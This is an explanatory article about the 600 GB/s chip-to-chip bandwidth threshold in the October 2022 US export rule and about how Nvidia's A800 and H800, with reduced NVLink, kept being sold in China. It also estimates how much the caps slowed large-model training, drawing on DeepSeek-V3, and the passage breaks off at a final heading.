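# The interconnect bandwidth threshold in the October 2022 US chip export rule, and Nvidia's A800 and H800

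## The October 2022 rule and why it measured chip-to-chip bandwidth

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers US export controls, defined those chips by how fast they compute and how fast they exchange data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits on both. The limit on data exchange, called the bandwidth threshold here, was 600 gigabytes per second. It lasted a year, during which Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, kept selling China versions of its best products that were below the limit only on bandwidth.

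### Why large models need many chips

Developers train large models on many chips at once because one chip has too little memory and is too slow. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, while Nvidia's A100, a leading chip for such work in 2022, holds at most 80. Training also needs memory for each parameter's gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and for some running averages. A common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes for GPT-3, which would fill the memory of 35 A100s. Speed is the harder limit, because training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a single A100 running continuously at its rated peak would need about 32 years to do them.

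Once developers divide the work among chips, the chips have to exchange data, and the amount depends on the method of division. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. After every step, the chips must combine their gradients so that every copy is adjusted in the same way. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the chip that holds the next few. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations of each layer across several chips, which must then exchange results at every layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so this happens many times in each step, and the chips often sit idle until the exchange finishes.

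Nvidia built NVLink, a fast connection between chips, for this kind of traffic. Nvidia's datasheet for its HGX A100 servers advertised 600 gigabytes per second from chip to chip (Nvidia, 2020). That was almost ten times the rate of PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer. NVLink joined the four or eight chips in one server. Data travelled between servers over a separate, slower network, often InfiniBand.

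Running a trained model is less demanding than training it because the parameters stay fixed, so there are no gradients to store or combine. Users' requests are also independent of each other, so a company can serve more users by adding separate groups of chips with no fast link between the groups. But developers still have to split a model that is too big for one chip. GPT-3's parameters alone need five A100s, and under tensor parallelism those chips exchange results for every word the model produces. Fast links therefore help with running large models too, but only a handful of chips need them, while training may use thousands.

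### The letter of August 2022

BIS first applied the two-part limit by private letter. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the A100, or its forthcoming successor the H100, to China or Russia. The limit included bandwidth from the start. Nvidia disclosed in its quarterly report for the period to 31 July that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip "achieving both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O [input/output] performance" at or above thresholds roughly equal to the A100's. It gave no figures for either threshold. The government said it was concerned that the Chinese or Russian military might end up using the chips.

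Nvidia estimated that about $400 million in sales were at risk in the following quarter. It also wrote that it was trying to fill Chinese customers' orders with products outside the new requirement, so it began looking for a chip just below the threshold before BIS had published the threshold. The government meanwhile acted to limit some of the letter's side effects. On 1 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), it authorised the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. It also let Nvidia fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year.

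Exporters call this instrument an "is informed" letter, and it binds only the company that receives it. AMD, a rival chip designer, announced that it was under a similar requirement. A questioner at a public BIS briefing on 13 October said that computer makers that built the same chips into servers had received no letters. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration, would not comment on whether BIS had sent any letters, but confirmed that the licence requirement of the 7 October rule now governed. Nvidia's paraphrase to its investors is therefore the main evidence of the letter's contents, though the company had legal reasons to get it right.

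### The test in ECCN 3A090

The October rule turned the private limit into a public definition that applied to every seller. The definition sits in a new entry on the US control list, ECCN 3A090 (the letters stand for export control classification number), which took effect on 21 October. As the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published it in the Federal Register, paragraph 3A090.a covers a chip that meets both of these conditions:

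- It has, or is "programmable to have", an aggregate bidirectional transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting all its connections to chips other than volatile memories.
- Its computing speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.

"Aggregate bidirectional" means that both directions and all links count towards the total, so a chip that can send 300 gigabytes per second while receiving 300 reaches the threshold. The exception for volatile memories excludes traffic between a chip and its own working memory. Without that exception, even the V100, the A100's predecessor, would have met the threshold, because it moves 900 gigabytes per second to and from its memory.

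On a plain reading, the words "programmable to have" cover a chip that ships with a lower setting if its buyer could reprogram it to run at 600 GB/s. To get under the threshold, a seller would have to lower the rate in a way the customer could not undo. The phrase also suits field-programmable devices, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase and which BIS lists among the types the entry includes.

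For the compute half, BIS gave the example that a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by bit length makes sense because AI chips tend to double their speed when bit length halves. Nvidia's A100 datasheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 624 trillion at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, all of which give a product of 4,992. If a chip's products differ, the highest one counts. Further clauses apply the same 4,800 threshold to analogue chips and other unusual designs.

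BIS applies these limits using the highest computing speed and transfer rate that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip in a laboratory. The computing speed is the theoretical maximum, with every processing element busy at once, and real workloads run slower. If a chip can also run "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips calculations involving zeros, BIS uses the dense figure, which is the speed without the shortcut. It therefore doesn't count the 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second that Nvidia also quotes for the A100 with sparsity.

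Three generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips show where the rule's threshold fell. Nvidia (2019) lists the V100 at 125 trillion operations per second on the units that do 16-bit AI arithmetic, and 300 gigabytes per second over NVLink. Nvidia's product page labels the NVLink figure "bi-directional", and the rule also counts bandwidth in both directions. According to Gwennap's *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead*, the H100 tripled the A100's raw performance. The fastest version of the H100 does about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, and its NVLink runs at 900 gigabytes per second.

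| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (TOPS) | Speed × 16 (limit 4,800) | NVLink, GB/s (limit 600) | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 2,000 | 300 | No |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| H100 | about 990 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |

The A100 exceeds the compute threshold by 4 per cent, and its NVLink rate of 600 gigabytes per second exactly equals the bandwidth threshold. Its PCIe connection adds another 64 gigabytes per second to the total. The two thresholds closely match Nvidia's August description of limits "roughly equivalent to the A100", and BIS very likely consulted the A100's datasheet when setting both.

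3A090 covered a chip only if it met both conditions. A chip with ten times the A100's computing speed but a transfer rate of 599 gigabytes per second would have fallen outside it, as would a chip with very high bandwidth but a compute product of 4,799. BIS chose to require both measures here, but in a lower-tier entry of the same rule, 3A991.p, it joined them with "or". That entry covers any chip that reaches either 8 TOPS or 150 gigabytes per second. It carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea, so a chip that fell under 3A991.p and not 3A090 could generally go to China without a licence.

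The rule also contained controls based on the customer. One required a licence for chips and other items that an exporter knew were going into a Chinese supercomputer, whatever the chip's own rating. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. At the A100's best 64-bit rate, about 5,100 chips would reach the 64-bit threshold if they fitted within that volume. Another control tightened existing restrictions on 28 named Chinese organisations.

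For a chip that did meet both conditions, the licence requirement was close to a prohibition. It covered exports to China, re-exports from third countries and transfers within China, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that the default answer was no. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, wrote in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* that the policy was a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. The rule also reached chips made abroad, if their makers had used certain American technology, software or equipment. Every chip factory uses at least some US-made equipment. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, concluded that every leading-edge graphics processor in the world now came under US jurisdiction. (Graphics processors, or GPUs, are the family of chips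 to which the A100 and H100 belong.)

### Why BIS measured bandwidth

In the preamble to the rule, BIS argued at length for keeping advanced chips from China, saying that China was using AI and supercomputers to speed up military planning, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. It said very little about why it chose to measure bandwidth. Where it introduces 3A090 in the preamble, BIS calls the chips "specified high-performance ICs" and gives no reason for counting their transfer rate.

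The October briefing, whose text BIS posted on the 28th, comes closer to giving a reason. Kendler explained that the restrictions applied only to chips above a very high level of performance that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". Kendler had already said that BIS drew its measures narrowly to disrupt commerce as little as possible. Together, these remarks present the bandwidth test as a way to keep the rule narrow, though Kendler did not name the products it was meant to leave uncontrolled. BIS also did not tie the test to AI training. When someone asked which parameters of AI it had considered, BIS answered that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI.

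The usual explanation comes from Allen's analysis for CSIS. Allen wrote that by targeting only chips with very fast interconnects, the White House was trying to confine the controls to chips designed for networking together in the data centres and supercomputing facilities that "train and run large AI models". China could still buy powerful parallel processors made for individual computers, such as video game consoles. Allen quoted no official for this, so it is a well-informed inference about motive. It covers running large models as well as training them, so it is broader than the version in which the threshold was aimed at training alone.

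The numbers mostly support Allen, although consoles are a poor example. Microsoft's Xbox Series X does about 12 trillion 32-bit operations per second, for a product of 384, so a compute threshold alone would not have covered it. Graphics cards for gaming PCs are a better example. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which went on sale five days after BIS announced the rule, does about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its product of roughly 5,280 is higher than the A100's, but it has no NVLink, only a PCIe connection of 64 gigabytes per second, so it stayed legal to sell in China. A compute threshold alone would have stopped exports of this consumer product.

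The filter also has a technical argument behind it. Fast chips with slow links work well for jobs that fit on one chip, but lose time on jobs spread over thousands. If the loss is large enough, a bandwidth limit can hold back the training of large models without restricting ordinary trade. The size of the loss depends on how well engineers can divide the work to reduce traffic between chips, and on which links the limit covers. The limit of 600 gigabytes per second applied to a chip's own connections, which in the A100's generation meant mainly NVLink inside one server. 3A090.a set no separate limit for the network between servers.

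Allen's reading also implies a weakness in the rule. If the bandwidth threshold was meant to separate data-centre chips from other chips, it worked only as long as manufacturers kept giving data-centre chips high bandwidth. Nvidia could reduce the chip-to-chip bandwidth of its best chip without changing the chip's computing speed. By the time of its *2023 Annual Report* (2023), Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which fell outside the licence requirements.

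## How Nvidia made the A800 and H800, and what it sold in China

### The A800

Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, a month after BIS announced the rule, because Chinese sellers were already advertising it. At least two large Chinese server makers were offering the chip, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022), and promotional material for one of their products had previously named the A100. The distributor Omnisky had posted specifications listing a chip-to-chip rate of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100. Clarke noted in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* that the chip otherwise appeared compatible with the A100.

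Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023), a product guide for the A800s that Lenovo sold in its servers, describes NVLink speed as the only difference between the A800 and the A100. The A800 still did 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which was above the compute threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence only because of its lower bandwidth.

Nvidia's spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second claim mattered because ECCN 3A090 included the words "programmable to have", so a slowdown that customers could reverse would arguably not have been enough to avoid the controls. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, and the department declined to comment.

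The spokesperson said the A800 "went into production in Q3". If that meant the calendar quarter, production started before BIS published its rule on 7 October. Nvidia's own third quarter ran to the end of October, so production may have started shortly after the rule. Either way, that is very early for a new chip, given that the government's letter reached Nvidia only on 26 August.

### How Nvidia slowed a finished chip

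CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave the explanation in March 2025, and it depends on how chipmakers deal with defects. A chip the size of the A100 has tens of billions of transistors, and many of these chips come out of the factory with a fault. Designers therefore include spare parts, and electrical fuses that can disconnect faulty parts. A fuse here is a tiny conductor on the chip that the manufacturer can permanently break with a pulse of current. The A100's full design, for example, has 128 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the chip with only 108 switched on, so it can use a chip on which several blocks have failed.

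Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to reduce their interconnect speed without reducing their processing power. Nvidia could do this after manufacture, without a new design or production line. The method also accounts for the assurance about programming, since a customer cannot repair a blown fuse with software. CSIS did not name its sources, but their account fits the dates. Nvidia publicly confirmed the A800 about ten weeks after the letter, and a factory takes months to make a chip of this kind even from a finished design.

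The H800 took a little more work than the A800. CSIS reported that Nvidia did some "minor" re-engineering and design optimisation for it, but CSIS gave no details. Nvidia had more opportunity to adapt the H100 than the A100, because the H100 was still forthcoming when the government's letter arrived, while the A100 had been on sale since 2020.

Government sources told CSIS that the rule's designers knew it would stop exports of the A100 and H100, and assumed that Chinese buyers would have to make do with the V100, a chip from 2017. The designers had also considered that Nvidia might make a chip for China that exceeded only one of the two thresholds, but they assumed that this would take the usual several years of development. According to these sources, they did not know that Nvidia could modify chips it had already made.

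These recollections are anonymous and date from more than two years later, and it is more comfortable to blame a technical surprise than a drafting mistake. There had also been a public hint about five weeks before BIS published the rule, when Nvidia's August 2022 filing mentioned "alternative product offerings" for Chinese customers, according to Converge Digest. But Nvidia could have meant older chips such as the V100, so the filing did not reveal the A800.

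The mistake mattered because the A800 was much better than the V100, the chip that officials had in mind. It does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast, and even its reduced NVLink rate is a third higher than the V100's 300 gigabytes per second.

### The H800

Nvidia confirmed the H800 on 21 March 2023. It said the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the chip (Nellis and Lee, 2023, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). The company declined to say how the H800 differed from the H100, saying only that its 800 series complied fully with export controls. A source in China's chip industry told Nellis and Lee that the main change was a transfer rate of about half the H100's.

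That description probably explains why some early accounts put the H800's NVLink rate at 300 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives 900 gigabytes per second for the module used in large AI servers and 600 for the card that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot, and 300 is half of the card's rate. But a specification sheet from the reseller Integral System lists 600 for the H100 PCIe card and 400 for the H800 version. Engineers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained models on H800s, reported that the server module's rate was cut from 900 to 400, which is 44 per cent of the original and roughly consistent with "about half". The correct figure is therefore 400 for both forms of the H800.

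Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed in 64-bit arithmetic. Scientists use 64-bit numbers in simulations that need high precision, such as weather or nuclear explosions, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The reseller's sheet lists a top 64-bit speed of 51 trillion operations per second for the H100 card and 0.8 trillion for the H800, a reduction of 98 per cent. The A800 had kept the A100's full 64-bit speed.

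It is unclear why Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the 800-series chips as basically identical to the originals apart from lower bandwidth and, on the H800, lower 64-bit performance, but gives no separate reason for the 64-bit cut. DeepSeek's engineers attributed both cuts to regulatory compliance, but they were customers and may have assumed it. The test in 3A090 did not require the 64-bit cut, because the H800's 16-bit speed alone put it far above the compute threshold.

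The rule's separate control on supercomputers is a more likely reason for the cut. At the server module's best 64-bit rate of 67 trillion operations per second, about 1,500 H100s would reach the control's 64-bit limit of 100 petaflops. With 64-bit arithmetic almost disabled, only the 32-bit limit of 200 petaflops matters, and reaching it takes about 3,000 chips at their ordinary 32-bit rate. A customer could thus have put roughly twice as many chips in the same space before the system counted as a supercomputer. The cut would also have made the H800 a poor choice for weapons simulation, one of the uses BIS named when it justified the rule. Both motives are guesses, since Nvidia would not describe the changes.

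### The four chips compared

The table uses the PCIe cards for computing speed and memory because the reseller's sheet compares the H100 and H800 in that form. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, and NVLink rates are in gigabytes per second. The A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia's datasheets, the A800 figures from Lenovo Press, and the H800 card's figures from Integral System. The table gives the H800 the same 16-bit speed as the H100 because the sheet lists 456 tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic, for both.

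| Chip | 16-bit speed | 64-bit speed | Memory (GB) | NVLink, PCIe card | NVLink, server module | Active links, server module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 80 | 600 | 600 | 12 |
| A800 | 312 | 19.5 | 80 | 400 | 400 | 8 (inferred) |
| H100 | about 756 | 51 | 80 | 600 | 900 | 18 |
| H800 | about 756 | 0.8 | 80 | 400 | 400 | 8 (inferred) |

NVLink consists of separate links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 12 on the A100 and 18 on the H100, which works out to 50 gigabytes per second per link on both chips. A rate of 400 gigabytes per second would therefore correspond to eight links at full speed. Nvidia could in principle have kept every link and slowed each one, but fuses are suited to switching off whole links.

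Nvidia left eight links running on each chip, fewer than the rule allowed. Including the PCIe connection, which also counts towards the limit, the total is 464 gigabytes per second for the A800 and 528 for the H800, whose PCIe connection is newer and faster. Nvidia could have left ten links running on the A800, for a total of 564, or nine on the H800, for 578, and stayed under the limit of 600. It may have wanted a margin in case BIS counted differently, or eight links may have been easier to wire up inside a server.

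Nvidia did not change the PCIe connection on either chip. Chips usually reach the network between servers through PCIe, so the NVLink cut slowed traffic inside each server without directly slowing traffic between servers. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 was a clear downgrade for data centres where thousands of chips work together. He was judging from the specifications alone, before any public results from training on the chip.

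### Customers and sales

In August 2022, Nvidia warned that about $400 million of quarterly sales were at risk. According to Converge Digest, it expected to lose those sales only if customers did not want its alternative products, or if the government refused licences or was slow to grant them. On its earnings call that November, as transcribed in AllMind AI's *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings Call*, Nvidia told investors that sales of alternative products had largely offset the effect of the restrictions. It did not say how much of those sales came from the A800.

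Demand grew through 2023 as Chinese companies raced to build their own versions of ChatGPT. Not all of them needed to buy chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in March that Chinese start-ups building language models could use cloud services from Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. A list of direct buyers therefore understates how many developers had access to the H800.

The largest reported orders came in August 2023. The Financial Times, citing several unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Baidu, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips (Reuters summary in Malay Mail, 2023). Of this, $1 billion was for about 100,000 A800s, roughly $10,000 each, to be delivered in 2023. The other $4 billion was for graphics processors due in 2024. When Yicai Global asked about the report, Nvidia said only that internet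 and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data centre equipment and often order many months ahead (*Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

These were orders, and much of the hardware may never have been delivered. The revised rule of October 2023 ended unlicensed sales of both chips before the 2024 deliveries were due, so Nvidia would have needed licences to fill that year's $4 billion of orders with A800s or H800s. The 100,000 A800s due in 2023 were more likely to have been delivered, though the rule came before the end of that year.

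Nvidia's accounts record actual sales, but they group the A800 and H800 with other products. CSIS added up the company's disclosed sales to China between 31 October 2022 and 31 October 2023, which came to more than $9 billion. That total includes chips that few customers used for AI, such as gaming graphics cards, so it is well above Nvidia's revenue from the A800 and H800.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, gave a narrower figure in November 2023. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, she told investors that products newly subject to licensing, sold to China and other affected destinations, had consistently brought in about 20 to 25 per cent of data centre revenue over the past few quarters. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $4.28 billion for the quarter to 30 April 2023 and $14.51 billion for the quarter to 29 October. The October figure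 was up 41 per cent from the quarter before, which implies about $10.3 billion for the middle quarter. The three quarters total roughly $29 billion, and 20 to 25 per cent of that is $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion.

This is still an upper estimate for the two chips, because it includes several other products and the A100s and H100s that Nvidia sold in the other destinations, such as Vietnam and some Middle Eastern countries. But it gives an idea of how the business had grown. In the last quarter alone, the share Kress gave comes to between $2.9 billion and $3.6 billion, at least seven times the $400 million that Nvidia had feared, a year earlier, losing in a single quarter. Most of that growth reflects the worldwide rush to buy AI chips after ChatGPT, and the A800 and H800 let Nvidia profit from that rush in China too.

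Buyers' behaviour also suggests they found the A800 and H800 good enough. CSIS cites reporting by The Information, a technology news site, that there was effectively no demand for smuggling the original chips into China on a large scale while the 800 series was on sale.

The exact number of A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold is not public. Dividing revenue by price doesn't give that number, because the H800 cost more than the A800 and Nvidia's data centre revenue also includes networking equipment and complete systems.

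## Training large models on the slower chips

Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s in large numbers. How much slower these chips were at training depended on how long they spent waiting for data to cross NVLink. They wait longest under tensor parallelism, because it requires them to exchange results at every layer.

### A worked example

Suppose the eight chips in one server share a single layer of a language model. The layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 8,192 numbers, and the chips process 4,096 tokens together. Developers do split layers across eight chips. For example, *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-parameter model trained this way on 480 A100s.

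A standard layer of this width has about 805 million parameters (12 × 8,192²). Each token needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 4,096 tokens take 6.6 trillion operations, or about 825 billion per chip. The server version of the H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At half that speed, which allows for the usual inefficiencies, it finishes its share in 1.67 milliseconds. The H800 takes the same time because Nvidia did not reduce its 16-bit speed.

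During this forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, the chips have to stop twice for an all-reduce, an exchange that gives every chip the sum of all the chips' partial results. At two bytes per number, each partial result here fills 67 megabytes. In the common ring method, where the chips pass pieces of data around a circle, each of eight chips sends 1.75 times that amount per exchange, or 235 megabytes for both. The H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink and the H800 can send 200, which is half of each chip's two-way rate. The two exchanges therefore take a total of 0.52 milliseconds on the H100 and 1.17 on the H800.

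| Chip | Computing (ms) | Exchanging data (ms) | Total (ms) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5.29 | 0.78 | 6.07 | |
| A800 | 5.29 | 1.17 | 6.46 | 6% |
| H100 | 1.67 | 0.52 | 2.19 | |
| H800 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 2.84 | 30% |

These figures assume that a chip never computes and exchanges data at the same time. They also leave out the delay in starting each exchange, and the work of comparing tokens with one another, which would add about 8 per cent to the computing. The assumption that chips run at half their peak speed is reasonable. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports a measured speed of 44 per cent of the 16-bit peak on H800s, including idle time, although much of the arithmetic was done in a faster 8-bit format.

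Other assumptions affect the result more. Zhao and colleagues achieved only about 160 of the H800's rated 200 gigabytes per second, and if the H100 falls short by the same proportion, the H800's extra time rises to 35 per cent. But a training step also includes a backward pass, which computes the gradients. It takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass but needs only the same two exchanges, so the H800 takes about 22 per cent longer over the whole step at rated link speeds.

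The bandwidth cap slows the A800 much less than the H800, even though both have the same NVLink rate and spend the same 1.17 milliseconds on exchanges. The H800 computes three times as fast, so exchanges take up 41 per cent of its time, compared with 18 per cent of the A800's. A fixed cap therefore slows training more as chips compute faster. If a later chip had twice the H100's computing speed and twice its NVLink rate, a version capped at 400 gigabytes per second would take over 80 per cent longer than the uncapped version. Nvidia later doubled the NVLink rate. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 1.8 terabytes per second for the B200, a chip from the generation after the H100.

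Engineers can hide much of this delay by overlapping communication with computing. If a chip works on one batch of tokens while it exchanges the results of another, the layer takes only as long as the slower of the two. On the H800 that is the computing, at 1.67 milliseconds, so with perfect overlap it would match the H100. Perfect overlap is hard under tensor parallelism because each calculation needs the result of the exchange before it. On a fast enough chip, even perfect overlap would not hide all the communication: the hypothetical later chip would finish computing in 0.83 milliseconds but the exchange would take 1.17.

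### The network between servers

The slower NVLink affected only traffic inside each server, and InfiniBand still ran at full speed between servers. Each of DeepSeek's servers had eight H800s and eight 400-gigabit-per-second InfiniBand adapters, which gave every chip 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues describe these adapters as compensation for the slower NVLink, but buyers of unrestricted chips had them too. *K2-V2* (2025) reports eight 400-gigabit adapters in each server of H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Tencent's H800 servers also had eight adapters' worth of bandwidth, 3.2 terabits per second, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Cloud Launches New High-Performance Computing Cluster*.

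BIS had not limited InfiniBand, so a Chinese company could link thousands of H800s at the speed available to an American company with H100s. Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism slowed little, because developers mostly run them between servers. NVLink, which BIS had limited, was still four times as fast on the H800 as each chip's share of InfiniBand, compared with nine times on the H100.

### Estimates from 2023

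The first public estimates came in May 2023, when the H800 had just gone on sale. Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) reported that industry experts said the H800 would take 10 to 30 per cent longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. The longer version of the story in Asia Financial gave the same range from Naveen Rao, chief executive of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies train models on limited hardware. The worked example's 22 per cent for a whole training step falls within that range.

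The claim about doubled costs has less support. The story's only example was hypothetical. An anonymous industry source said that if a Chinese chip took twice as long, training would cost $20 million instead of $10 million, and argued that Alibaba or Baidu could easily afford the difference.

Rao thought engineers could get round the bandwidth limit "algorithmically" and did not expect it to become a real barrier for about ten years. Cade Daniel, a software engineer at the AI infrastructure company Anyscale, said the restriction would have mattered more if models had kept getting bigger, as the industry had expected two years earlier. By 2023 researchers were trying to make models smaller and cheaper, which also reduced the traffic between chips.

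Tencent estimated in April 2023 that its new H800 cluster would cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to 4. Jiemian's *Tencent launches new HCC* shows that the 11 days came from Tencent's own earlier systems, on which it had already reduced the time from 50 days. Tencent rated the new cluster at three times the computing performance of the previous generation. The H800 was therefore a large improvement for Tencent, but the comparison doesn't show how much faster H100s would have been.

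Nvidia said the rule forced it to make products with "an expanding gap between the two markets". Bill Dally, its chief scientist, said the gap would grow quickly because training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. Nvidia had a commercial reason to argue that the restriction would hurt more over time, since the US government was more likely to tighten a limit that looked ineffective.

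The worked example supports Dally's conclusion more strongly than the reason given for it. Faster chips widen the gap, but larger models alone do not. If the layer's width doubles, the computing quadruples while the data to exchange doubles, so the H800's extra time in the forward pass falls from 30 per cent to 17 per cent. Larger training runs also need more chips, but most of the extra traffic is between servers, where the H800 had no disadvantage.

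The gap might also have grown because Nvidia later extended NVLink beyond a single server. Its GB200 system connects 72 chips at 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's V3 model could produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user if its chips communicated over InfiniBand, and about 1,200 on the GB200 system. By the same formula, 72 chips capped at the H800's rate would reach about 270. These are theoretical limits on running a model, but they matter for training too, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate large amounts of text. Dally's prediction was never fully tested, because BIS dropped the bandwidth threshold five months later, before Nvidia had released a successor to the H100.

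### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the most detailed public account of large-scale training on H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 H800s. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading American models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes through only eight of them, plus one expert that all tokens share. The model therefore uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, which is known as expert parallelism. The system had to send each token's data to the chips that held its experts and then send the results back.

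DeepSeek trained V3 without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues describe as inefficient with the H800's limited bandwidth. To fit the model into memory without it, DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, stored some data in 8-bit form, and recalculated some intermediate results instead of keeping them.

DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four of the eight servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once for each server it visited, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside. In the time InfiniBand took to deliver one copy of a token, NVLink could forward it to an average of 3.2 experts. V3 used eight experts per token, spread over up to four servers, so it needed only about two per server. NVLink had capacity to spare for this traffic, and InfiniBand was the bottleneck. An H100 cluster with the same adapters would have had the same bottleneck, so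 DeepSeek's best-known adaptation to slow links mostly addressed a network that the US rule had not slowed.

Even with this limit, moving tokens between servers took about as long as computing, so without overlap the chips would have sat idle roughly half the time. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that pairs a batch in its forward pass with another in its backward pass. The chips compute on one batch while sending the other's tokens, and DeepSeek reported that almost all communication happened during computation as a result. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8-bit form, which halved the traffic in that direction. The chips still waited about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step for work to reach their stage of the pipeline.

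The remaining drawback was lost processing power. DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 streaming multiprocessors (15 per cent), the blocks that do the chip's arithmetic, to moving data, and asked hardware makers to build separate circuits for the job. Developers with unrestricted chips also use multiprocessors this way. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 512 B200s, with 24 to 32 multiprocessors on each chip reserved for expert traffic.

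A.X K2's developers also did without tensor parallelism, as they had for its predecessor, A.X K1. They trained A.X K1 on H200s, which had enough memory to make tensor parallelism unnecessary, according to *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). K2-V2's developers also used H200s but chose tensor parallelism. The two A.X models came after V3, and A.X K1 used DeepSeek's published communication software, so they can't show what DeepSeek would have done with H100s, but they do show that its approach makes sense on chips with full-speed links. DeepSeek published no comparison between H800s and H100s, so the exact performance loss is unknown, but it was probably small for this design.

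DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). The main training run took 2.664 million of these, or 54 days on the full cluster. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $5.576 million.

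DeepSeek said that the $5.576 million left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure is also based on an assumed rental price for the chips, not what the company spent on hardware. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on GPU servers. In testimony to a US House committee, Allen (2025, *DeepSeek*) said the $5.576 million also left out post-training, but DeepSeek's breakdown includes 5,000 GPU hours for it.

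A shortage of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than slow links did. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over two thousand. They did not name the policy, but the most likely one is the October 2023 rule, which stopped further sales of H800s to China.

### Whether DeepSeek used restricted chips

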